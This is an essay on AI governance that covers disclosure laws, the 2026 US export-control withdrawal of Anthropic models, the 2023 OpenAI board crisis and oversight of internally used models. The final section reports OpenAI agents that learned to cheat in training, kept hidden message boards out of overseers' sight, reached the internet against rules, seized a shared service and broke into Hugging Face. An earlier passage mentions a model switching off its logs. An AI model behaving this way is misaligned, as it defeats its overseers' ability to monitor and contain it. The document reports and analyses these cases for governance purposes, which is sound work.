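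The choice between these proposals depends largely on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a national regulator with the power to hold models back might be enough. Lifland expects the safety work to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In that case, a national license would not provide enough time, and the United States would need an agreement with China.

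### Laws that make a company describe its decisions

Most of the AI safety laws now in force leave the decision with the company and require it to explain how it decides. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's internal governance and how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

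SB 53 also creates part of an escalation path by requiring companies to give staff who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A company that weakens its framework, or makes any other material change to it, must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

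The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign its safety chapter to assign four jobs: overseeing how the company handles severe risks, managing those risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that all of it is effective. Developers must also give the people in these jobs enough money, staff, information and computing power. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognized way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

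| Rule | Start | Duty on internal responsibility | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers governance | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code, under the AI Act | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 | Assign the four jobs and resource them | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

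A company could comply with any of these rules while letting its chief executive make the final decision alone. In the earlier example, where the model switched off its logs, he could still launch it on March 1 under SB 53 if the company's published framework allowed that. He might not have to report the behavior, because California's reporting rule excludes deception that appears only in a test designed to provoke it.

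The American fines are also small. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. That rate comes to $67 billion a year, and the European maximum for a company with that revenue would be about $2 billion. Even so, employees, journalists and courts can hold the company to a published rule, and most other companies never have to write one down.

The White House has tried a voluntary version. On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which developers should have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of directors who receive reports from all of them. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution"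 crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". At Meta and at SpaceX, xAI's parent company, the independent directors would owe their seats to the executive they were supposed to check.

Some laws go further and let a government override the company's decision. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market, and can fine it for refusing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. The United States had no comparable law in June 2026, when it made a developer withdraw two AI models.

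### The withdrawals of June 2026

On June 2, Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyberattack capabilities. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

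Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards, on June 9. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model. In response, the company disabled both models for all its customers.

Two weeks later, on June 26, the government let a small group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, but only to a few partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general release but limited it at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news" for his users. Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto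 Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given GPT-5.6 "the green light" for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the framework "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise described the result as involuntary licensing. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. But because OpenAI agreed, there was no official decision to appeal.

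### An export rule used as a recall

Lutnick issued the order through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, he relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about items that foreign military intelligence might use. American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order applied within Anthropic's offices.

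The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the export rules as "a strained fit". The Biden administration had written a control category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025. No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful, because Lutnick withdrew it after 18 days.

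Lutnick signed the letter, but the government never explained who had advised him or whether the NSA agreed. It didn't publish the letter or its reasons either, so outsiders had to assemble an explanation from several accounts:

- Anthropic's statement of June 12 reported that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described, verbally, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.
- Reuters obtained the letter, in which Lutnick cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia (Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*).
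- On July 1, Anthropic added that the government had acted after seeing a report by researchers at Amazon, as MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) records.
- Lutnick announced on X that he had withdrawn the controls after an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", but did not publish the evaluation.

These accounts are compatible, because a foreign spy could exploit a weak safeguard. They don't explain why this weakness justified a worldwide withdrawal, or what standard the next developer would have to meet.

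### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The lack of published reasons mattered more because Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that can exclude a supplier from defense work. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems around the same time.

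Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. The administration was still defending its position in court in August.

The Pentagon deserves some sympathy from anyone who thinks elected governments should make public decisions, because a company that dictates how an army may use its tools is also making a public decision in private. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company, and it did. The designation went further than switching suppliers, because it threatened the rest of Anthropic's business.

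Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who suspected that the June order was another attempt to hurt Anthropic. The evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, also had to limit a launch two weeks later, which suggests that officials were worried about the technology itself. But OpenAI received a request before its launch and clearance 12 days after it, whereas Anthropic received an order on a Friday evening. Officials may have learned from the first case, or they may have favored OpenAI because of those better relations. If the government had published its criteria, outsiders could at least have compared the two decisions.

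### Testing the other objections

The most common objection to government control is that officials have limited expertise, and the June events partly support it. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which rival models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the matter, and it added safeguards against the reported weakness before Fable 5 returned, so the problem was probably real.

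The American and British governments had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The American government had people who understood the model, but nobody outside it knows whether Lutnick consulted them. The reply to this objection is therefore to give the decision to an expert body, although expert bodies can fail too. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and it grounded the plane only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

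The objection about secrecy looks stronger now than it did in June. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found smaller developers unhappy about this. Their reaction is understandable, since they may have to meet standards that only their larger rivals have seen. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information in early November. Some secrecy is justified because publishing a working bypass would help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding who decides, how long they have, or which dangers count.

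Officials who can block a product worth billions can also ask for favors in exchange for approving it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could use approval to extract concessions and eventually to restrict speech. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. Nobody has shown that either happened in 2026. The danger would be greater with superintelligence, because a government that decided which system could run might also keep the best one for itself.

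Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releases could slow American developers and help Chinese rivals. The delays in June and July were short, and nobody has measured their effect. The greater harm may have been to foreign customers' trust. A hospital in Germany learned that an official in Washington could switch off its supplier overnight without giving a public reason, and it may prefer a European or Chinese model next time. A predictable process would reduce that harm, but only an international agreement would deal with a Chinese developer that kept going while American ones waited.

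### What a statute could specify

Anthropic complied with the June order but objected to how the government had reached it. It repeated that government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers he identifies and add protections against favoritism. The Center for American Progress would allow only temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

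A law along these lines might limit an emergency order to 14 days. The agency would have to give the developer its evidence within two days and publish a summary within a week, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. To extend the order, it would have to persuade a judge with a security clearance. Under such a law, Lutnick would have had to defend his letter in court by June 26 or let it lapse. A mistaken order would still harm the developer, but only for two weeks.

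Congress would need to write the right of appeal into the law. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. Anthropic could fight the supply-chain designation on constitutional grounds partly because the government had been so public about its reasons. A company that receives a private letter with few details has much less evidence to support such a claim.

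An independent agency would help if it stayed independent. Trump dismissed a nuclear safety commissioner in 2025, so fixed terms alone look like weak protection for the people who would judge AI models. The agency would also have to update its tests faster than normal American rulemaking allows, and exempting it from those procedures would remove one of the safeguards against arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science is so immature. He would still give the government the final say because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

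### Models that stay inside the company

A government that controls only releases would have no say over a superintelligent system that its developer kept to itself. The timeline in Trump's voluntary framework starts when a developer plans to share a model with outside partners. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, write that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. They worry that faster progress would widen the gap between what a company has and what everyone else can use.

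Lutnick's letter restricted Anthropic's employees only on the basis of nationality. A Canadian engineer needed a license to use Mythos 5, but an American colleague could have kept using it to help build its successor. That distinction made some sense if the danger was foreign spies, but it would make none if the danger were that the model itself might escape or sabotage its successor.

Amodei's November proposal would close much of this gap by covering training and internal use and requiring a risk assessment at the start of each. Officials would still have to learn that a model existed. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. A model might help train the next one before the office receives that summary.

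## The 2023 OpenAI crisis and whether formal authority holds under pressure

A right to refuse means little if its holder must give way as soon as staff, investors and suppliers object. The best-known test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him then left the board. The evidence that has come out since supports a narrower conclusion than many people's view that no board can control a leading AI company.

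### Four votes out of six

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial company. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Three of the nonprofit's six board members worked at the company, namely Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work there and owned no shares in it.

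The directors were in a strong legal position. Choosing the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's main duties, and no shareholders could vote the directors out. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company. It could veto a merger, a dissolution or a change to the company's structure, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit.

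Dismissing Altman took four votes, and neither he nor Brockman was likely to vote for it. Sutskever had considered proposing the dismissal for at least a year, according to his October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which was the case only after several directors had left. The Verge Today (2026) reports that the four remaining directors unanimously signed a document on November 16, the day before they announced the dismissal. If one of them had changed sides, the vote would have been tied and Altman would have kept his job, which helps explain why they told almost nobody.

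### From Friday noon to Tuesday night

On Thursday evening the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. She called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon on Friday that he was fired. OpenAI announced it immediately. The directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, expecting him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, and so did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki.

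Microsoft at first accepted the change, saying on Friday that it remained "committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023). But by Saturday evening, its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him.

OpenAI's directors had an alternative of their own, at least briefly. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and that the other directors were more supportive than he was. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. Toner has denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disputed that her colleagues supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute.

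Executives meanwhile told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. On Sunday the directors appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. He replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back and now returned to her old job. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and members of their team.

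On Monday nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter to the board. They included Murati, whom the board had put in charge three days earlier. Fan and Nguyen quote the letter's main passages. The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, and that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd.

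Many of the signatories also had money at stake. According to press reports at the time, investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt.

By Tuesday Altman was texting Microsoft's executives about possible directors. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* identifies several candidates from exhibits that the court later released in fuller form. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and to the investor Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. Nadella later testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion.

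OpenAI announced a deal late on Tuesday, November 21, Pacific time. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Taylor became chair of the board, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined, and D'Angelo stayed. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. A week later OpenAI confirmed that Microsoft would have a non-voting board observer and that a committee of directors would oversee an independent review. Altman told staff that the company hadn't lost any employees.

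### What they later said under oath

Most of the sworn evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves, so Altman's firing was only part of the case.

Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the three independent directors, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He recommended dismissal. He did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would make the board's discussions "disappear". Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her account with several of the people it concerned, and told the lawyers that it hadn't occurred to him to do so.

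One section of the memo concerned whether a new model had to go before the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Sutskever admitted that he had not realized at the time that his knowledge of this was only secondhand. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

McCauley made a broader complaint, testifying that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter. Altman answered that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology, but he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release. Murati testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another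 person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. In an email that weekend, Microsoft executive Scott attributed the dismissal to Sutskever's growing disagreements with Altman (*The fate of civilization is at stake*, Internal Tech Emails, 2026). Nadella, also at Microsoft, called the board's handling of it "amateur city" and testified that nobody had ever given him a specific reason for the dismissal.

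These witnesses had interests in the case. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His evidence is more credible because it hurt Altman despite these ties. McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all described Altman as someone whose word they could not rely on. The evidence for this general description is fairly strong, but it is weaker for some individual incidents because much of the memo repeated what Murati had told its author.

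The trial ended without a decision on the merits of Musk's claims. On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lead lawyer responded with the word "Appeal", though the legal team had not yet decided how to proceed (IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*). Even a decision on the merits would not have established whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, because the case was about Musk's donations and the promises he said the founders had made to him.

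### A breakdown in trust

The new board commissioned the only formal investigation of the dismissal. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

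The summary is more favorable to the old board than the board's reputation suggests. WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. But they had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilize the company. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", so the directors could have kept him.

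OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders can't check which incidents WilmerHale examined or how it judged them. The committee also existed because of the deal that had brought Altman back, and the employees who wanted him back had proposed its chair. Summers looks more independent, because Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had warned Altman that appointing him was "too risky", and Altman accepted him anyway.

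Toner and McCauley replied that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). Their reply doesn't contradict the finding about product safety, which rules out the popular story that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous new system. But the reply limits what else anyone can conclude from the finding. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about a launch can't judge whether the launch is safe. A board that dismissed him over trust could therefore be protecting its ability to oversee safety, even if it didn't object to any particular model.

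### Three explanations of the reversal

The most pessimistic explanation is that the board's power was never real. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI had protected its directors from ordinary shareholders but not from "superstakeholders", people or companies outside the usual group of shareholders with a large stake in future profits, such as employees paid in equity and a supplier that is also an investor. Altman came close to agreeing in a 2024 podcast. He said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn’t quite work", and he called this a governance failure.

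The events fit this explanation only in part. The dismissal took effect, and the directors appointed two chief executives in three days, even though many investors and employees wanted Altman back by the time they appointed the second. No investor or employee could legally remove the directors. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Altman pointed out that the old board had rehired him and appointed its own successors (Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). In return, one of the directors stayed, Altman and Brockman stayed off the board, and outside lawyers investigated. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, after the investigation.

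The directors could not make anyone work for them, though. In principle a nonprofit board can let its company collapse rather than give in to a threat to destroy it, and Toner's reply to the executives suggests that she had considered this. But if OpenAI had collapsed that week, much of its staff would have gone to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and already had a license to OpenAI's technology. That made letting the company collapse nearly pointless, because the same people would have continued similar work at a company that answered to ordinary shareholders.

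A second explanation is that the power was real and the directors used it badly. The review supports this, and so does Sutskever, who said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. The directors had apparently not made sure that their interim chief executive would stand by the decision. Her replacement, Shear, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The 700 employees had little reason to trust the directors when the person just hired to run the company was still asking for their reasons.

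The directors had only four votes, so they couldn't risk giving Altman or Microsoft a week to lobby one of them. That was a reason to stay silent before the vote, but not after they had announced the result at noon on Friday. They had the most to gain from explaining themselves in the three days between the announcement and the employees' letter.

A better explanation from the board might still have failed. Brockman and Pachocki resigned on the first day, and Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees was already promising to follow Altman. Microsoft made its public offer before the staff sent their letter, so nobody can separate the effect of the offer from that of the board's silence. With better preparation, a few hundred people might have stayed neutral instead of about 30, but that may not have been enough to keep the company running.

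Altman's defenders offer a third explanation, that employees and investors rightly corrected a poor decision. The staff saw Altman at work every day, while Toner and McCauley visited mainly for board meetings. The directors had not heard his side and were relying heavily on one executive's screenshots. If four directors can remove a company's leader without explanation, the company arguably needs some check on their power.

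However, the two executives who knew most about the evidence changed sides without deciding it was wrong. Sutskever voted to bring Altman back because, as he put it, "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (CTech). At the trial he still said that Altman's conduct was not conducive to building safe AI. Murati was still describing the same problems in 2026. Most other employees had never seen the memo, and they risked losing money if the company fell apart. Their revolt shows how badly they wanted OpenAI to survive, but it is poor evidence about whether the directors had judged Altman correctly, because the same threat would have worked just as well if the directors were right.

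The second explanation fits the most evidence. The directors had real power but prepared poorly, and Microsoft's offer made the consequences very hard to reverse.

### The leverage against the board

| Source of leverage | In November 2023 | What a developer could arrange in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can leave | Nearly 670 of 700 threatened to go | Little by contract; a trusted successor would help |
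| Another employer | Microsoft offered jobs to everyone | Limits on group hiring in investors' contracts, if lawful |
| Computing power | OpenAI depended on Microsoft's cloud | Guaranteed service whoever is chief executive; a second supplier |
| Equity | Unvested shares and a pending sale | Vesting and sale terms that survive a change of leader |
| The board's silence | No examples for staff, no reasons for Nadella | A prepared statement and a file of evidence |

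The threat of staff leaving is the hardest to remove. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and few people would want a law that kept engineers in a job they had come to distrust. A developer could ask a large investor to promise not to hire the developer's staff as a group for, say, six months after a dispute with the board. Agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers can break antitrust law, so the promise would have to be narrow, and a court might still strike it down.

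Microsoft's offer to take in OpenAI's team was unusually credible. The company estimated the cost at roughly $25 billion, including unvested shares, or an average of about $36 million for each of 700 employees. Such an offer would be harder to make now, because investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, about ten times the price in the 2023 share sale. If the cost of matching employees' unvested shares had grown in proportion, a company making the same offer would need roughly $250 billion. But employees with ten times as much at stake also have a stronger reason to fight a board that threatens the value of their shares.

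Access to computing power is easier to secure by contract. GeekWire's account of that week describes Microsoft offering jobs but doesn't mention any threat to cut off OpenAI's computing. Microsoft may not have needed to make one, since the directors knew OpenAI ran on its machines. A supply contract could guarantee a year of service regardless of who ran the developer or whether its board had stopped a launch. A developer could also write its share-sale agreements so that buyers couldn't withdraw just because the chief executive had changed. Buyers could still offer a lower price, though, because they would think a company in chaos was worth less.

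Succession planning would have taken little effort. Before the vote, the directors could have shown the evidence to Murati, their choice for interim chief executive, and asked whether she would defend the decision to the staff. They may have assumed that she would, because she had supplied much of that evidence. If she and every other senior executive had refused, the directors would have had a good reason to stop and reconsider. Hearing from the other people named in the memo would also have helped.

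The directors could have prepared a fuller statement in the same way. They may have kept quiet partly to protect Murati, who still worked at the company. But at least one of their examples didn't depend on her, because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without telling the board. The directors could have told the staff about the launch on Friday afternoon and given Nadella and the senior managers a longer account in confidence. Many employees might have thought the launch was a weak reason to dismiss anyone, but they would have been arguing about something specific.

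### Dismissing a leader and delaying a model

The 2023 crisis is indirect evidence about most of the decisions a developer approaching superintelligence would face, because the directors did not try to stop a training run or a release.

Dismissing a founder threatens nearly everyone in the company. Employees lose the person who hired them, investors lose the person they backed, and neither group knows what the new leader will do. A six-week delay, as in the earlier example of the March 1 launch, is much less frightening because the engineers would keep their jobs and shares during the extra tests. Some would be annoyed, but it is hard to imagine 96% of the staff resigning over the delay. The two delays that OpenAI's current safety committee formally requested caused no public revolt.

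A delay is also easier to explain and undo than firing a chief executive. The directors can point to a test result and say what result would change their minds. In 2023 they asked people to accept their judgement of Sam Altman's character, which they couldn't prove in a short statement and which no further test could settle.

Even so, the board's power to hold a release depends partly on its power to replace the chief executive, since that is its main remedy if he ignores the order. A chief executive who believes the staff would bring him back within a week has less reason to obey. The 2023 crisis may therefore have also weakened the board's ability to enforce smaller refusals, such as holding a release, even though no such refusal was at issue.

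Some refusals would resemble the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman more than a short delay. Suppose the directors decided that the company should not build superintelligence for ten years, or at all. The value of employees' shares would collapse, and the researchers who most wanted to do the work would have a reason to do it elsewhere. Rivals would probably try to recruit them immediately. A board that could easily enforce a six-week delay might fail to enforce this decision, for much the same reasons as in 2023.

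### What a fair test would look like

One crisis can't establish how boards generally behave under pressure. OpenAI had a very popular chief executive, inexperienced directors and a rich partner that wanted its staff. All three mattered during the same five days, so nobody can tell from this case alone which was decisive. A less admired leader might have left quietly. Anthropic's directors have different legal powers and a different staff, and they have seen the mistakes OpenAI's board made.

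Stokel-Walker wrote on the third anniversary that the oversight of these companies may be weaker than it appears. That is a reasonable worry, but it needs a better test than a second attempt to dismiss Altman. A later refusal would be good evidence that a board's authority holds if it met most of these conditions:

- The directors refuse a particular training run, internal use or release that the chief executive has said he wants. If he already agrees with them, their authority is not under any pressure.
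- Going along with the refusal costs the company something that staff and investors notice, such as a lost contract or a lead over a rival.
- The directors tell the people affected why they refused and what would change their minds.
- The work stays stopped until that condition is met. It doesn't resume under another name or after someone has redefined the risk.
- The directors who refused are still in office a year later, unless they chose to leave for unrelated reasons.

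Neither OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra nor the safety committee's two requests clearly meets the first condition, because there is no public sign that management objected to either.

A failed refusal would also be informative if the directors had prepared for it. Suppose they had lined up a successor, explained their reasons on the first day and secured the company's computing supply, but the staff still forced them to abandon a six-week delay. That would be much stronger evidence than the events of 2023 that the directors' power is illusory.

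## Whether authority reaches training and internal use

A board that holds firm on every launch may still miss dangers from models used only inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. A committee that reviewed only releases, however strictly, would not have reviewed that model.

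### Harm without a launch

An unreleased model can also do damage more slowly, by shaping the models that come after it. It may write their training data, grade their answers or help design them, so a flaw in its behavior can spread to them before anyone outside the company has seen any of these models.

Habits of this kind form in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents cheated in increasingly elaborate ways and the training reinforced the cheating. That run contributed to the research model. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart also learned to leave each other messages. When the company wiped their improvised message board in July, they had a new one within days.

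A year earlier, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had warned that companies would likely use their most capable systems internally first, and never release some of them. A developer that automates its own research can pull ahead of its rivals, and then has less reason to sell them access to its best model. The paper concentrates on two dangers. One is that a company might unknowingly use a "scheming" system, one that secretly pursues its own goals, for AI research. The other is that the company itself might gather enough power out of sight to threaten democratic government.

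The paper makes five proposals:

- Extend safety policies to internal use, and test for scheming before it begins.
- Set rules for which employees may use an advanced system, and for what.
- Create an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team to supervise these decisions and enforce the rules.
- Tell cleared staff and relevant government agencies what the system can do and how the company has made it safe, before internal use starts.
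- Plan with governments for emergencies that get past the other measures.

Stix and colleagues drew on existing rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which can restrict laboratory work long before there is a product. They also reviewed more than 20 AI laws and bills from the United States and the European Union, and found that the word "deploy" could usually be read broadly enough to cover internal use. That reading offers weak protection until a court or regulator adopts it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach.

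The OpenAI case shows a problem with the first proposal, which calls for testing a model before internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time, with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities. Earlier warning signs had appeared during training. An oversight board that acted only when researchers wanted to start using a model would have stepped in after both the warning signs and the attack. The board would also need authority over how the company contains a model during training and testing.

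### Which policy covers an internal model

OpenAI has two relevant policies, and the one with legal force appears to cover less. Not For Private Gain compared the Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework applies to models OpenAI uses internally and requires OpenAI to stop developing any model that reaches the Critical level. The Frontier Governance Framework largely concerns models deployed externally and has no such requirement, but OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for violating it.

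Not For Private Gain is a critic of the company, and the word "largely" allows for some coverage of internal use, as SB 53 requires. Still, a company that has written one promise for regulators and a stronger one for itself can weaken the stronger one more easily.

Even the Preparedness Framework ties most of its duties to a model's demonstrated capabilities, which OpenAI was still measuring in the July tests. A developer therefore needs precautions based on what a new model might be able to do, at least until the developer has test results.

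Anthropic's Risk Reports cover models used only internally, but they appear only every three to six months, sometimes after a model is already in use. At OpenAI, the break-in came less than seven weeks after staff are first known to have noticed trouble, so the whole sequence could have happened between two reports. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help with research is a more useful timescale, though it wouldn't cover the tests themselves.

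### Three chances to stop

OpenAI published its account of the incident on August 26, with a longer technical report. Together they show what people at the company saw and decided:

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no stop |
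| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | They took the service offline, closed the known holes and rebuilt it |
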